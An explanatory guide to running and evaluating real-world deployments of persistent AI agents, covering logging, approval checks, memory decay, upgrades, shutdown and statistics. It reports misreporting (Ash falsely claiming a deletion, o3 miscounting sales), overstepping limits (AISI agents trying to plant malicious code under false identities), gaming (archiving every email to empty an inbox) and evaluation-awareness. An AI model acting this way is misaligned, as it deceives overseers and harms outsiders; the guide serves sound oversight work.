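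The extended testing provisions have applied since 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation extending real-world testing*. The main duties for high-risk systems apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* by AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator. Developers can therefore test a system against the requirements more than a year before they must meet them.

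Most of the deployments in the table would fall outside Article 60 even in Europe, because selling snacks and raising money for charity aren't high-risk uses. An agent like Luna probably would be high-risk, since it hires staff and can recommend dismissing them. If Andon Labs had tested Luna under Article 60, it would presumably have had to tell applicants about the AI before their interviews.

The consent rule still leaves out many of the people agents affect. The Act defines a subject as someone who participates in the test, so a stranger who only receives an agent's email arguably has no right to be asked for consent. Researchers who want to protect outsiders will have to do more than the Act requires.

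### Operation: what to log and who decides

An agent's own account of its work is a poor record. Ash falsely reported a deletion, and o3 miscounted sales. A success message from a tool shows only that the call went through. Wang and colleagues keep separate entries for what the agent proposed, whether the system allowed it, what the system sent and what effect anyone observed. For an order of 24 cans, these might be the agent's request, a manager's approval, the supplier's confirmation and a count of the cans that arrived.

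The team should log its own interventions with the same care, including their exact wording. If Andon Labs had logged its question to Luna before the dismissal only as "staff consulted the agent", the entry would have left out the most important part, the wording of the question.

To control what agents do, Wang and colleagues place a check between each consequential request and its execution. The check has four possible results, with the strictest applicable one taking priority:

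- Deny, if the request breaks a rule.
- Escalate, if a person with the right authority has to decide.
- Hold, if a necessary fact is missing but may still arrive.
- Allow, if the request passes every test.

Suppose an agent may spend up to $80 per purchase. The system would deny a $120 order. It would hold a $60 order until a set deadline if the supplier hadn't yet confirmed the price. It would escalate a $60 order that committed the team to a yearly subscription. Once the price or the approval arrived, the system would check the request again from the beginning, because someone may have withdrawn the agent's permission in the meantime.

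The escalation rules also specify in advance whom the agent should ask. Under these rules, Ash would have asked its owner to confirm the email reset.

### The UK institute's runs with live internet

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, learned in July 2026 how agents can behave without firm external limits. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI gave agents a simulated hacking challenge and access to the live internet for downloading tools. It also turned off the developers' misuse filters, as it often does to measure a model's full abilities.

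In 10 of 122 runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and created false identities to support its request. A human maintainer rejected the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm. Nine of the ten runs used Anthropic's Mythos 5, about a fifth of the 43 runs AISI did with that model. However, most of the 19 actions came from a single line of activity by one agent, and AISI says it can't estimate how likely such behaviour is elsewhere.

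AISI had not specifically told the agents to avoid using the internet this way or deceiving people, so the incident doesn't show that they would have disobeyed such an instruction. But it shows that a team can fail to foresee what it needs to forbid. A network that connects only to approved download sites blocks everything else, including actions nobody thought to prohibit. People can also argue an agent out of following written instructions, as the researcher did by rewording orders until Ash complied. Both problems are good reasons to enforce limits outside the agent's instructions, through network rules, account permissions and payment controls.

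External limits have gaps too. In Wang and colleagues' design, holding a tool's credentials does not by itself let an agent directly change important records, but they warn that an agent can still make a harmful request that passes every check. For example, an agent allowed to email a supplier can make it a false promise.

The unsanctioned actions started on 25 July, but the security alert did not come until 28 July, so the agents had up to three days before anyone could respond. AISI stopped every run within an hour of the alert. The alert came from AISI's general security monitoring, as this evaluation had no live monitoring for such behaviour. AISI is now adding it and will require a justification for internet access. On 1 October AISI published an update on its security changes and the work still to do.

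A stopping rule needs a trigger, a way to detect it and a named person who can act at once. Without such a rule, the decision falls to whoever is watching, like the owner in *Agents of Chaos* who panicked over an apparent loop and shut down an agent. A team should also check that the agent can do its task within the rules. In some of AISI's runs, a mistake in the prompt made the task seem impossible within the rules, which may have encouraged the agent to look for other ways to do it. Some agents went beyond the task even with correct instructions.

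### Upgrades: freeze, schedule or stagger

A team can keep the agents unchanged for the whole run, change them on announced dates, or change some before others. Keeping them unchanged suits a week-long experiment such as the one on Moltbook. It is harder to justify over several months, because participants may keep running into a fault that the team could fix. Changing some agents first limits the damage if a new version fails, since the others are still running the old one.

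*Working Through Representation* (Chen, Ling and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-month study with scheduled changes. The team, mostly from Microsoft Research Asia, had built a workspace called MalleableSpace, in which people and agents arrange notes, documents and tasks on a canvas. Seven experienced users of AI agents tried it in their own work, with a 30-minute introduction and no assigned tasks. They met the researchers every week for one or two hours to discuss updates and problems.

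The workspace began with a built-in agent that couldn't reach participants' other tools. After two weeks, one participant reported having to upload papers again and copy notes from an existing reference library. Another couldn't give the agent access to a code repository and had to pass its proposals to a separate coding agent. In week 4 the team let participants connect their own agents, and between weeks 7 and 9 it gradually allowed those agents to inspect and change more of the workspace. The participant with the repository later reported that an agent had changed the code based on conclusions reached on the canvas.

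The paper documents its upgrades better than most of the deployments do, giving the week and reason for each major change. The researchers also made many smaller changes, mostly bug fixes, without listing them by date. The participants directed their agents much more closely than Luna's employers directed Luna, so the study is a better guide to organising upgrades than to predicting what an unattended agent will do after one.

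### How memory degrades

Freezing the model and scaffold doesn't keep a persistent agent the same, because its memory continues to change. Zhu, Ro and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agents Are Aging Too*, tested this in over 400 runs of 50 to 200 sessions. They gave ten memory systems computer-generated conversations containing known facts, and asked questions about those facts at intervals. They distinguish four kinds of "aging":

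- Compression: a summary drops a detail that the agent will need later.
- Interference: similar entries accumulate, and the agent retrieves the wrong one.
- Revision: a fact changes, but the agent gives the old version.
- Maintenance: an event such as a change of model makes the agent lose facts it had kept.

Luna's lost staff handbook could be a case of either compression or maintenance.

One of the systems keeps notes that the model manages itself, much like OpenClaw's memory files. By the last check, 76% of the tracked facts were missing from these notes with GPT-4o-mini, but only 9% with a newer OpenAI model. Another system, which stored the original conversations and searched them, lost none of the facts, but its accuracy still fell by 37 percentage points with either model because similar entries interfered. It rarely answered that it didn't know, so a participant would often have received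 a confident wrong answer.

To test an upgrade, Zhu and colleagues replaced the model at session 30 and compared the results with runs that kept the original. The change had little effect on memories that store and search past material, but could greatly alter those that the model keeps rewriting. In one of these, replacing Claude Haiku 4.5, apparently with the newer Haiku 5.5, increased the loss of stored facts by 64 percentage points by session 50. In the self-managed notes, replacing GPT-4o-mini reduced the loss by 21 points. So a team can't assume that a better model will preserve an old memory better.

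The conversations were generated and the models were mostly small and inexpensive, so the percentages may not carry over to an office or a shop. They're probably optimistic in one respect, because accuracy was lower when the researchers asked for something that depended on a remembered fact, such as an email to "my gym", than when they asked for the fact directly.

The sensible precaution before an upgrade is to copy every memory file and prepare questions with known answers. The team can ask a copy of the agent these questions before the upgrade and again over the following days, since a new model may take several sessions to rewrite the notes. Using a copy keeps the test out of the working agent's memory.

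Restoring the saved files doesn't undo what the agent has done since. If a team restores Monday's memory on Thursday, the agent will have no record of the printer it ordered on Tuesday and may order another. Wang and colleagues also distinguish resetting a digital state from repairing effects in the world. Before restarting the agent, someone has to add a note of everything it has bought, promised or sent since the files were saved.

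### Shutdown

Wang and colleagues have two rules that are useful here. Withdrawing an agent's authority prevents new actions but doesn't cancel obligations it has already created, and ending an episode doesn't mean that the agent has fulfilled it. Stopping the software is therefore only the beginning of a shutdown. A full one has six steps:

1. **End scheduled tasks.** The team cancels wake-ups and looks for programs running outside the agent. Ash's two endless background programs, for example, could have continued after the model itself had gone.
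2. **Revoke credentials.** This includes tokens held by partners and participants. At Edge Esmeralda they were spread over at least three services.
3. **Settle obligations.** Someone goes through the logs for unpaid orders, refunds, appointments and promises, then completes, transfers or cancels each one with the other party's knowledge. A payment sent just before the credentials expired needs checking with the bank.
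4. **Return or delete personal data.** Participants may want a copy of what their agent stored. Deletion has to cover partners' systems and backups as well as the agent's own files.
5. **Archive the agent's state.** The archive should contain the memory, instructions, logs and version numbers. It will often contain personal data too, so the consent form must state at setup what the team will keep and for how long.
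6. **Interview participants.** People can describe mistakes they corrected without reporting them, or explain why they stopped using an agent.

The published accounts cover setup and operation much more fully than shutdown. AI Digest can archive the agents it retires, but the organisers of Edge Esmeralda have not said what became of theirs. The workspace study is the clearest example of the last stage. Chen and colleagues interviewed all seven participants for about an hour each. They collected only the workspace material that participants chose to share, and analysed it along with the group chat and recordings of the meetings and interviews.

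AISI gives the best account of dealing with outsiders afterwards, though it had not planned for any to be involved. It worked with GitHub, which hosted the software project, to remove what the agents had left behind and notify the users they had contacted. It also wrote to other affected parties and plans an independent review. A planned deployment could prepare for the same steps, starting by keeping a list of everyone its agents contact.

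### An illustrative four-week plan

The plan below is an illustration with invented numbers. A research team has four agents order supplies and book equipment for an office of 40 people. The team wants to know whether, after two weeks of use and a change of model, the agents still follow the spending rules they received on the first day. Recruitment and ethics review come before week 1 because they can take months.

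| Week | Stage | What the team does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Setup | Confirms consent, opens accounts, sets the limits, runs a two-day trial with pretend orders, then freezes all versions |
| 2 | Operation | Runs the agents for eight hours a day and reviews the logs every evening |
| 3 | Operation and upgrade | Copies all memory on Monday, gives two agents the new model that day and the other two on Thursday |
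| 4 | Operation and shutdown | Takes the last orders on Monday, stops the agents on Wednesday evening, then settles accounts and interviews staff |

The agents work for 13 days, a total of 416 agent-hours. They share a prepaid card with $500 on it, and the payment system rejects any purchase over $40. The mail server delivers their messages only to staff and to five suppliers that have agreed to take part. Anything else waits until one of two named approvers explicitly approves it.

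If a message or payment gets past these limits, the team stops the agent responsible. If personal data leaves the office's systems or the logs stop recording, it stops all four agents. To track the agents' memory, the team asks copies of them 20 questions about the spending rules and events from week 2. It does this before the upgrade, the day after it, and just before shutdown.

On the last two days the team cancels scheduled tasks, withdraws the agents' access and checks every order against the suppliers' records. It interviews 12 staff members, including some who hardly used the agents, and sends short questions to the suppliers. It deletes personal data that it doesn't need for the analysis and gives everyone a deletion date for the rest. One team member stays available for another month, because a supplier's invoice may arrive long after the agent that placed the order has stopped.

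## What a short deployment can establish

After a deployment ends, the team must decide which conclusions the logs support. Suppose one of six agents in a two-week office trial emailed a confidential file to an outsider. The table ranks five claims the team might make about this, starting with the one a short deployment supports most easily.

| Claim | In the example | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
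| The behaviour occurs | An agent sent a confidential file to an outsider | A record from outside the agent, such as the mail server's log |
| How it came about | The agent relied on an outdated permission in its memory | The full sequence of messages, memory files and tool calls |
| How often it occurs | Agents do this in 2% of requests for files | A fixed definition, a count of all such requests, and many independent agents |
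| What caused it | Without the outdated permission, the agent would have refused | Copies or groups that differ in one respect, with several runs of each |
| Whether it would occur elsewhere | Agents in other offices would do the same | Repeats with other people, tasks and models |

The rows are ranked by difficulty, but a team can skip one. For example, it could use copies of the agent to show that outdated permissions cause disclosures, without knowing how often such permissions occur in real offices.

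One confirmed email settles the first claim, just as one counterexample was enough for Shapira and colleagues. The second claim needs a detailed trace. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (Ge, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 355 papers, describes a case at Anthropic in which users complained that a research tool missed information that was easy to find. The developers couldn't tell whether the agents wrote poor search queries, chose poor sources or ran into broken tools. They located the failures after adding tracing to the live system.

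A trace shows the path to one failure, but not whether the agent would have behaved well without the outdated permission. To find that out, the team has to change the memory and see what the agent does. *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) has a good design for this. It gives the same model no memory, a neutral memory or a biased memory, with five trials of each, and measures how much worse the tool calls are with the biased memory than with the neutral one. This separates the effect of the bias from any harm caused by having a memory at all. The biased memory made tool calls worse in every model in the study.

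Repeats matter because some models vary considerably between runs. Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, gave agents a memory and no task, and ran each of six models three times. GPT-5 and o3 took on practical projects every time, and Claude Opus 4.1 turned to philosophy every time, but Grok 4 behaved differently in each run. A single run per model, as in the published results of Emergence World, would not have shown that Grok 4 was less consistent than the other three.

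### Six agents and no failures

Suppose instead that none of the six agents disclosed anything. If each agent has a probability *r* of failing during the trial, the chance that *n* independent agents all get through it is (1 − *r*)^*n*. The highest rate that is still compatible with a clean record, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − *r*)^*n* = 0.05, so *r* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

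If six agents run without a failure, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is 39%. At that rate, a team would still see no failures among six agents about one time in twenty. Getting the limit below 5% takes 59 agents without a failure, and getting it below 1% takes 299.

Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, used this reasoning to warn surgeons about small studies of keyhole operations. None of the series they examined had a major injury to a blood vessel that led to death or the loss of a limb. The true rate could still have been as high as 4 in 1,000 operations for the largest series and 12 in 100 for the smallest. They recommend 3/*n* as a shortcut for this upper limit when *n* is above 30. With six agents, it gives 50%, which is too high.

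The 39% limit is the worst failure rate that fits the data, not the expected rate, so a company that plans to deploy 100 agents shouldn't plan for 39 failures. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that such cautious figures can cause problems in later calculations, and that researchers should instead combine the data with what they already know. With so little data, the starting assumption has a large effect. If every rate was equally likely beforehand, the expected rate after six clean records is 12.5%. The Jeffreys prior, another common neutral assumption, gives about 7%. A team with relevant simulation results has a better starting point than either, and should publish its assumption along with the answer.

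### Why 1,200 interactions can be worth 57

The formula requires independent trials, and requests to the same agent aren't independent because they share its memory and instructions. An agent that has saved the rule "check with the owner before sending files" will probably pass most tests of that kind, while one that has lost the rule may fail most of them. Testing either agent 200 times largely measures the same memory file again. If each of the six agents handled 200 requests without a failure, setting *n* to 1,200 would therefore give a limit of 0.25%, which is too low.

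Medical and educational researchers have the same problem when they assign whole clinics or classes to a treatment. They correct for it with the effective sample size:

*n*_eff = *N* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

Here *N* is the total number of observations and *m* is the number for each agent. The intraclass correlation, *ρ*, is the share of variation that lies between agents rather than within them, as *Intra-cluster correlation coefficients in primary care patients with type 2 diabetes* explains for patients and clinics. With *ρ* = 0.1, the 1,200 observations are equivalent to 1,200 / (1 + 199 × 0.1), or about 57, independent observations. The table shows how much this number changes with *ρ*.

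| *ρ* | Effective sample | Highest failure rate compatible with no failures |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,200 | 0.25% |
| 0.01 | 401 | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | 57 | 5.1% |
| 0.2 | 29 | 9.7% |
| 0.5 | 12 | 22% |
| 1 | 6 | 39% |

When *ρ* is 1, all of an agent's interactions turn out the same way, so the effective sample size is six, the number of agents. The last column is approximate because it is calculated by applying a formula for independent trials to an effective sample size. The team can't estimate *ρ* from a run without failures, because the outcomes don't vary, so it has to take a value from earlier runs or give a range.

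A value of 0.1 is plausible but may be too low. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* puts most correlations in practice between 0 and 0.20, but language models can be far more repetitive than students. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) reports correlations between 0.50 and 0.93 when a model rated the same answer ten times, so the ten ratings gave only as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. An agent's requests differ from one another, so their correlation should usually be lower.

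Adding agents helps much more than adding interactions per agent. Six agents with *ρ* = 0.1 can never be worth more than 60 independent observations, however long they run, whereas 60 agents with 20 interactions each would be worth 414. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion about benchmark questions. In its example, running 100 tasks four times each gives a standard error 68% lower than running ten tasks 40 times each. But some repetition is necessary, because when GPT-4o attempted the hardest questions in the GAIA benchmark 64 times each in the same study, about 70% of the variation in its results came from differences between attempts at the same question.

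Agents that talk to one another aren't independent either. In *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents*, Zheng, Luo and Luu (2026) gave groups of eight copies of one model short briefs about a budget and let some groups discuss it for 30 rounds. They then gave every copy a personality questionnaire unrelated to the budget. The answers had shifted about 0.18 points more per trait, on the questionnaire's scale, in the groups that talked.

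Zheng and colleagues conclude that researchers should count each interacting group as one trial. With *n* = 1, the upper limit on the failure rate after a deployment without failures is 95%, so a single clean run of six agents in one chat provides almost no evidence of how often other such groups would fail. The loss of information was smaller in their own data, where eight agents still provided at least as much information as four independent ones. Copies that wrote to themselves for just as long showed about three-quarters of the extra shift seen in agents that talked to each other, and the remaining difference could have been chance, so an agent working alone may drift too.

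### Separating an upgrade from everything else

A before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of an upgrade from the effects of everything else that changed at the same time, which in Project Vend included tools, procedures and customers. Even a complete list of upgrades isn't enough to explain changes in performance. *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026) followed a deployed agent whose performance also changed when no release was recorded. A change in who reviewed the agent's work hid a real improvement until the analysis adjusted for it. A team can keep a change in reviewers from distorting the comparison by having the same reviewers score a shuffled mix of old and new outputs without knowing which is which.

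There are four ways to isolate the upgrade itself.

In a parallel-versions design, the team upgrades a random half of the agents and leaves the rest alone. Ge and colleagues report that Anthropic ran old and new versions of its research tool side by side during updates to avoid interrupting tasks in progress. If tasks had been randomly assigned to the two versions, this arrangement would also have served as a comparison. Six agents are too few for a convincing result, however. They can be divided into two groups of three in only 20 ways, so even if every upgraded agent outperformed every other agent, the two-sided *p*-value would be 0.10.

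In a staggered design, the team upgrades one agent at a time, in random order. If each agent improves just after its own upgrade, a holiday or a new company policy is an unlikely explanation, because either would affect all the agents in the same week. Six agents can be upgraded in 720 different orders, so this design can produce much stronger evidence than a single split. It also takes longer, and the agents keep accumulating memory in the meantime.

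To compare an old model with a new one, the team can restart an agent from a saved memory. They load the memory into several copies running each model and give every copy the same requests. Szeider similarly gave each of 18 saved histories to all six models and asked them to rate their own experience on a ten-point scale. Grok 4 gave itself a 1 after reading histories from its own runs, but an average of 9.3 after reading Claude Sonnet 4's. GPT-5 averaged 3.7 on the same Sonnet histories, so both the model and the history affected the ratings. The copies must have no access to real accounts, so this method can't show how people would respond to the new version.

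If errors fall after a model upgrade and rise again when the team restores the old model, the improvement is less likely to be a coincidence. But the agent will still have the notes that the new model wrote, so errors may stay low even with the old model. In that case, the team can restore the earlier notes in a copy of the agent and check whether errors rise again. If they do, at least part of the improvement came from the notes.

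### A gain that shrinks

In this invented example, eight agents answer questions from a company's staff for four weeks. After two weeks the team picks four at random and gives them a new model. Reviewers count the answers that contain an error.

| | Weeks 1–2 | Weeks 3–4 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upgraded agents | 20% | 11% | −9 points |
| Unchanged agents | 20% | 14% | −6 points |
| Difference | 0 points | −3 points | −3 points |

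The unchanged agents' error rate fell by six points, perhaps because staff had learned to ask clearer questions. That leaves three points of the nine-point gain for the upgrade. If the team had upgraded all eight agents, it might have announced that the new model nearly halved the error rate.

This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that without the upgrade both groups would have improved by the same amount. Picking the four worst agents for the upgrade would break that assumption, since agents that had an unlucky fortnight tend to do better in the next one whatever the team does. A shared channel would also break it if the unchanged agents could read the upgraded agents' answers and copy them. The unchanged agents would then improve too, and the three points would understate the effect of the new model.

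The three-point difference may also be due to chance. Suppose error rates fell by 12, 10, 8 and 6 points for the upgraded agents, and by 9, 7, 5 and 3 points for the others. There are 70 ways to divide these eight numbers into two groups of four, and in 14 of them the groups' averages differ by at least three points in either direction. If the upgrade did nothing, random assignment would therefore produce a gap this large one time in five.

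### How people behave in a trial

Many people who use an agent in a field deployment know that researchers are watching. To study how this affects a trial, Brown, Reeves and Sherwood ran one of their own (*Into the Wild*, 2011). They gave 20 people, in four groups, a photo-sharing iPhone app and interviewed them after two or four weeks about why they had used it.

Much of the use came from a sense of obligation to the researchers. Participants searched for things to photograph, prepared lists of suggestions for the interview and apologised for commenting too little. People adjust their behaviour to what they think the researchers want, an effect psychologists call demand characteristics. Participants can also ignore a system to reject the researchers' involvement.

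Agent deployments attract some participants who want the agents to succeed and others who want them to fail. Many residents of Edge Esmeralda wanted the village's agents to work, while the newsroom's journalists wanted a good story about a shop that failed. Neither group's behavior shows how an indifferent employee would treat an agent in an ordinary week.

A single participant can also change the result. In one of the four groups, an enthusiast texted the others before football matches to remind them to use the app. Katherine Long's 140 messages may have had a similar influence on the newsroom shop. Brown and colleagues value such participants for their insights, which don't depend on the participants being typical. That reasoning holds for the first two claims in the ranking, but for a claim about frequency, the team should also calculate the result without its most active participant.

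Brown and colleagues described the app to two groups as a general photo tool and to the other two as a tool for football supporters. The second pair photographed mostly football, but they were football fans and might have done so anyway. In one of these groups, use fell sharply after two big matches. Brown and colleagues think the group had fewer matches to photograph, but the novelty of the app could also have worn off. Letting some participants start two weeks late would help separate these explanations. If novelty is responsible, the newcomers will be active while the original participants lose interest, whereas if there are few matches to photograph, both will use the app little.

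Agents may react to a trial as well. According to Tekofsky, by late 2025 agents in the AI Village more often assumed that they were in training or an evaluation. Gemini 3 Pro, for instance, wrote in its reasoning that it was New Year's Eve "in this simulation". An agent that treats real recipients as part of a test might take more or fewer risks with them.

Brown and colleagues reject the goal of reproducible trials because people and their relationships vary too much. This goes too far for claims about rates and causes, since variation is a reason to run more trials. But they also recommend running the same system several times in different ways, which provides the evidence the fifth claim needs. An agent that fails with volunteers, journalists and bored office staff will probably fail with other people too.

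### Slow faults and ageing results

Some faults can appear on any day. If such a fault occurs on average once per 30 agent-days, six agents running for two weeks (84 agent-days) have about a 94% chance of showing it at least once. Other faults take time to develop. If a memory file causes trouble only after 20 days of notes, a two-week run will miss the problem however many agents it includes. The number of agent-days is therefore useful for estimating the chance of finding the first kind of fault, but not the second.

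*Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (2026) describes state drift, in which an agent has the current fact in its context but still acts on an older version. For example, a supplier might move its delivery day from Tuesday to Thursday, and the agent might keep planning for Tuesday even though both days are in its context. State drift may be a slow fault, since few such facts change in two weeks. More reasoning may not help, since turning it on for one model did not improve accuracy on 50 test items.

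Zhu and colleagues needed 50 to 200 sessions to study how memory degrades, but an agent with one session a day completes only 14 in two weeks. They also note that the other memory benchmarks they compare leave the memory system unchanged, and so miss faults that appear when a team replaces the model or moves the stored memory. A team can speed up part of this testing by feeding a copy of the agent several months of invented messages. This will reveal problems with storage and retrieval, but not how real colleagues would adapt to a forgetful agent.

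In a longer run, the models may be out of date by the time the results appear. Tekofsky reports that by the end of 2025 GPT-5.2 had not invented resources as o3 did, and that Gemini 3 Pro kept working through setbacks, unlike Gemini 2.5 Pro. An early failure still shows what one version did, but its frequency is weak evidence of how often the successor will fail in the same way. Findings about mechanisms should last longer. If a scaffold identifies the owner only through text, an impostor can imitate that text, even if newer models are harder to fool. Saving the scenario behind each failure would let a team rerun it on every new model with little effort.

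### The case for open-ended exposure

These limits make it reasonable to ask whether field trials are worth the trouble. Brown and colleagues cite Davies and Kjeldskov, who argued that field trials take a lot of work and that laboratory studies would find much of the same. They also cite Rogers's reply that many usability problems don't arise in the laboratory, and that a field trial shows how people would use a system rather than how they should. Sherwood, Reeves and colleagues, in *Large Scale User Trials*, add that researchers often can't set their criteria in advance when nobody knows what people will do with a system.

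In the AI Village's chess tournament, the only checkmates came from agents that used Stockfish, a chess program, instead of working out their own moves. In another AI Village task, the goal was to empty an inbox, and Gemini 3 Pro archived every email at once. Both would have counted as successes on a benchmark that measured wins or remaining emails. Ge and colleagues found that controlled evaluations of agents are common but evidence from sustained operation is more limited, so there are probably more faults like these to find.

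Tekofsky concedes that people could have foreseen the Village's main failures, though not their severity or form. Teams can imagine more faults than they can test, and a field deployment helps them decide which to test first, even if a careful team could have written tests for the Village's failures in advance.

An open-ended search also turns up coincidences. A team that compares 20 unrelated measures before and after an upgrade should expect one to cross the usual 5% threshold by luck, so it needs to test any surprising result on fresh data. In the confidential-file example, the team could load the agent's saved memory into 50 copies with no access to real email, remove the outdated permission from half of them, and repeat the request. If 20 of the 25 copies with the permission sent the file and only one of the 25 without it did, the team would have good evidence that the permission was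 the cause for that agent and that request. It would still have to check other offices' agents to learn how many have a similar note in their memory.

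## Reporting to the public and to peers

Outsiders can rarely repeat a field deployment because the office, its people and the agent's memory have all changed by the time the results appear. They therefore have to judge a team's conclusions from what it publishes, and some forms of publication let them check far more than others.

### Five forms of publication

| Form | Example | What a reader can check | What a reader must take on trust |
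|---|---|---|---|
| Company post | Project Vend | Whether the figures agree with each other and with later posts | Sales, staff interventions, the choice of anecdotes |
| Live stream with replay | AI Village | What the agents did on screen and in the chat | Staff decisions made off screen |
| Preprint with linked raw logs | *Agents of Chaos* | Each published case, against the conversation behind it | How many failed attempts the authors left out |
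| Organisers' essay | Edge Esmeralda | The arithmetic, and public by-products such as the funding ledger | Nearly all the counts and testimonials |
| Press interview | Andon Market | Whether the founders' statements agree with earlier ones and with reporters' visits | The accounts, and what staff told the agent |

Linked logs are the most useful for checking a particular claim. For the case in which Ash disabled its email client, Shapira and colleagues link to six days of the Discord channel and to Ash's own session on 7 February, so a reader can count how often the researcher pressed for the deletion. A live stream has more material, but hardly anyone could watch it all. The AI Village ran for 540 agent-hours a week in August 2026, and one person would have needed about 13 working weeks to watch a single week of it.

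*TRANSECT* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) describes software that makes long logs easier to check. The software puts recorded events, token use and short labels for what the agent was doing on a single timeline. It links each one to the matching lines of the transcript, so readers can check the labels against the transcript. It also accepts OpenClaw's logs. Language models can write the labels, but Pilditch and colleagues warn that a label isn't correct just because several models agree on it.

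The same team can also describe one result differently in two publications. In Emergence World's mixed town, close to 55% of all votes were in favour of proposals. Akkil and colleagues present this in the company's post as the strongest evidence of real debate in any town, but in the paper they describe it as near gridlock, among agents that couldn't agree on shared priorities.

### One researcher's 115 days

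Alzahrani studied his own agents from 31 January to 25 May 2026, and his definitions are worth copying. In his framework, PARE-M (Persistent Agentic Research Environment Measurement), every figure must have a numerator, a denominator, a time window and a rule for calculating it. Version 0.1 has seven measures.

| Measure | Rule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Active-day fraction | Days with at least one logged event from the main agent, divided by calendar days | 96 / 115 = 0.835 |
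| De-duplicated records | Log entries left after removing copies | 75,671 |
| Active time | Gaps between events, each capped at 30 minutes, added together | 579.7 hours |
| Cache-dominance ratio | Tokens the model reread from stored context, divided by all tokens | 82.9%, for 1–25 May only |
| Output rate | Memory entries recording finished work, divided by active days | 482 / 96 = 5.02 |
| Governance-event rate | Memory entries recording failures, checks, corrections or new rules, divided by active days | 889 / 96 = 9.26 |
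| Breadth | Kinds of work found in the files | 10 |

The definition of an active day is easy to apply, but a single scheduled wake-up could make a day count as active even if Alzahrani did no work. His logs also begin on 2 February, two days into the study, so 96 is a minimum.

The software stored some events in several places, so he removes duplicates. He counts entries with the same identifier once, and compares entries without identifiers by time, role, type, tool and opening text. The totals still depend on how a program reads the logs. He reports 18,596 tool results but only 2,385 tool calls, and doesn't explain the gap, although each result should follow a call.

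An output is a dated memory entry recording that someone finished or delivered a piece of work, such as a manuscript draft, a teaching guide or a software fix. Alzahrani excludes repeated entries about the same item and discussions that produced nothing. This is much better than counting files, since his teaching folder alone held 1,488, and software may have generated many of them. But a finished manuscript and a small fix each count as one output, so a rate of five a day is a poor measure of how much he achieved.

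He and his agents both wrote the memory entries. If an agent recorded a failed launch as a success, much as Ash recorded a deletion that hadn't happened, that launch could be among the 482 outputs. The 99 daily memory files also outnumber the 96 active days, which suggests that some outputs came from days not counted in the denominator.

The governance rate is even harder to interpret. A passed software test and an email sent twice by mistake each add one to the total, so a higher rate could mean a more careful system or a more faulty one. Alzahrani warns in his supplement against using the 889 events as a rate until someone has sorted them, but in his main text he gives the rate of 9.26 a day and cites it as evidence that the agents expanded his capacity.

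He doesn't claim that the agents made him more productive. He had no baseline, didn't fix a list of outputs in advance, and didn't systematically count abandoned work. The logs didn't show a drop in the effort required of him, because he delegated more kinds of work as the system grew. He describes this as an expansion of capacity, not proof that the agents replaced labour. Even that description is generous, because it implies a comparison with his earlier capacity, which he didn't measure.

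He proposes judging such systems by the cost of each finished item. He recorded spending about $1,961, or roughly $4 per output, but he hasn't fully checked that total against invoices, and it leaves out his own time.

Alzahrani was the author, the user and the subject, so he knew what each entry meant. But nobody with a different interest decided whether a borderline entry counted as finished work. He lists an independent audit of some governance events among his next steps. For example, two people could separately classify the same 100 entries and publish how often they agreed.

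### Logging the prompts where nothing happened

In *Memory as Infrastructure*, Helwig (2026) reports on eight months of software development with Claude Code, supported by a memory system that he and the agent built. The system relies on hooks, small programs that run automatically at set moments, such as when a session starts or a prompt arrives. From 2 July 2026, every hook wrote a line to a log before doing its work, so a crash left a record. If a hook stopped running altogether, a warning appeared at the start of the next session. By 30 August, the log held 78,933 runs and 85 failures.

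For ten days in August, Helwig also logged every prompt, whether or not the system reacted to it. Of the 68 prompts, 14 looked like requests to build, investigate or decide something. The system added a reminder from memory to three of those 14 and to none of the other 54. Helwig found all three reminders relevant. If he had logged only the reminders, readers wouldn't know about the 54 prompts where the system could have interrupted needlessly and didn't. If those prompts were independent, the 95% upper limit on its rate of needless interruption is about 5.4%.

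Including the uneventful prompts can also mislead. The median time spent searching memory was 0 milliseconds across all 68 prompts, because 54 of them needed no search, but 2.5 seconds across the 14 that did. A team that published only the first figure would make slow searches look instant.

Helwig also found in the log that two of the three reminders had gone to automatic messages that nobody would act on, so he changed the system to skip such messages. He states that he excluded five reminders he triggered as tests. Before the change that made reminders rarer, the system interrupted about four in five relevant prompts, but he treats this figure only as background because he no longer has the number of prompts it was based on.

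The ten days had about a sixth of the usual activity and are a small part of the eight months. Helwig's claim that no failure was silent covers only the kinds of failure the log was built to catch. A hook that crashed before writing its line to the log could still fail silently. The agent also calculated every number in the paper. Helwig has released the code and the queries so that others can check the method, but has withheld the logs because they would identify the project.

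He has also registered a test in advance, in which the system will withhold its reminders for 14 days but log each one it would have given. If it withholds at least five warnings against rebuilding something that already exists, and nobody rebuilds anything, he will count that as evidence against the reminders. A shop could use the same approach by logging every customer message, then reporting both the number of unwise discounts and the number of times customers asked for a discount.

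### Choices that change the meaning

An anecdote can show that something happened, but readers easily take it as typical. Emergence AI's post lists five broader implications of its study, and two of them rest on a single agent out of 50, Mira, which cast the deciding vote for its own removal and tested whether its billboard posts could influence the human operators. One sentence would be enough to say how many agents did something similar and how the team found the examples.

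Choosing what to count matters as much as choosing the denominator. Akkil and colleagues report that agents in the Grok town made about 25 offers to buy votes and five offers of bribes. When the researchers checked the records of all five towns, they could confirm only two vote trades and no completed bribes. A reporter could use the same logs to write that vote-buying was widespread or that it almost never happened.

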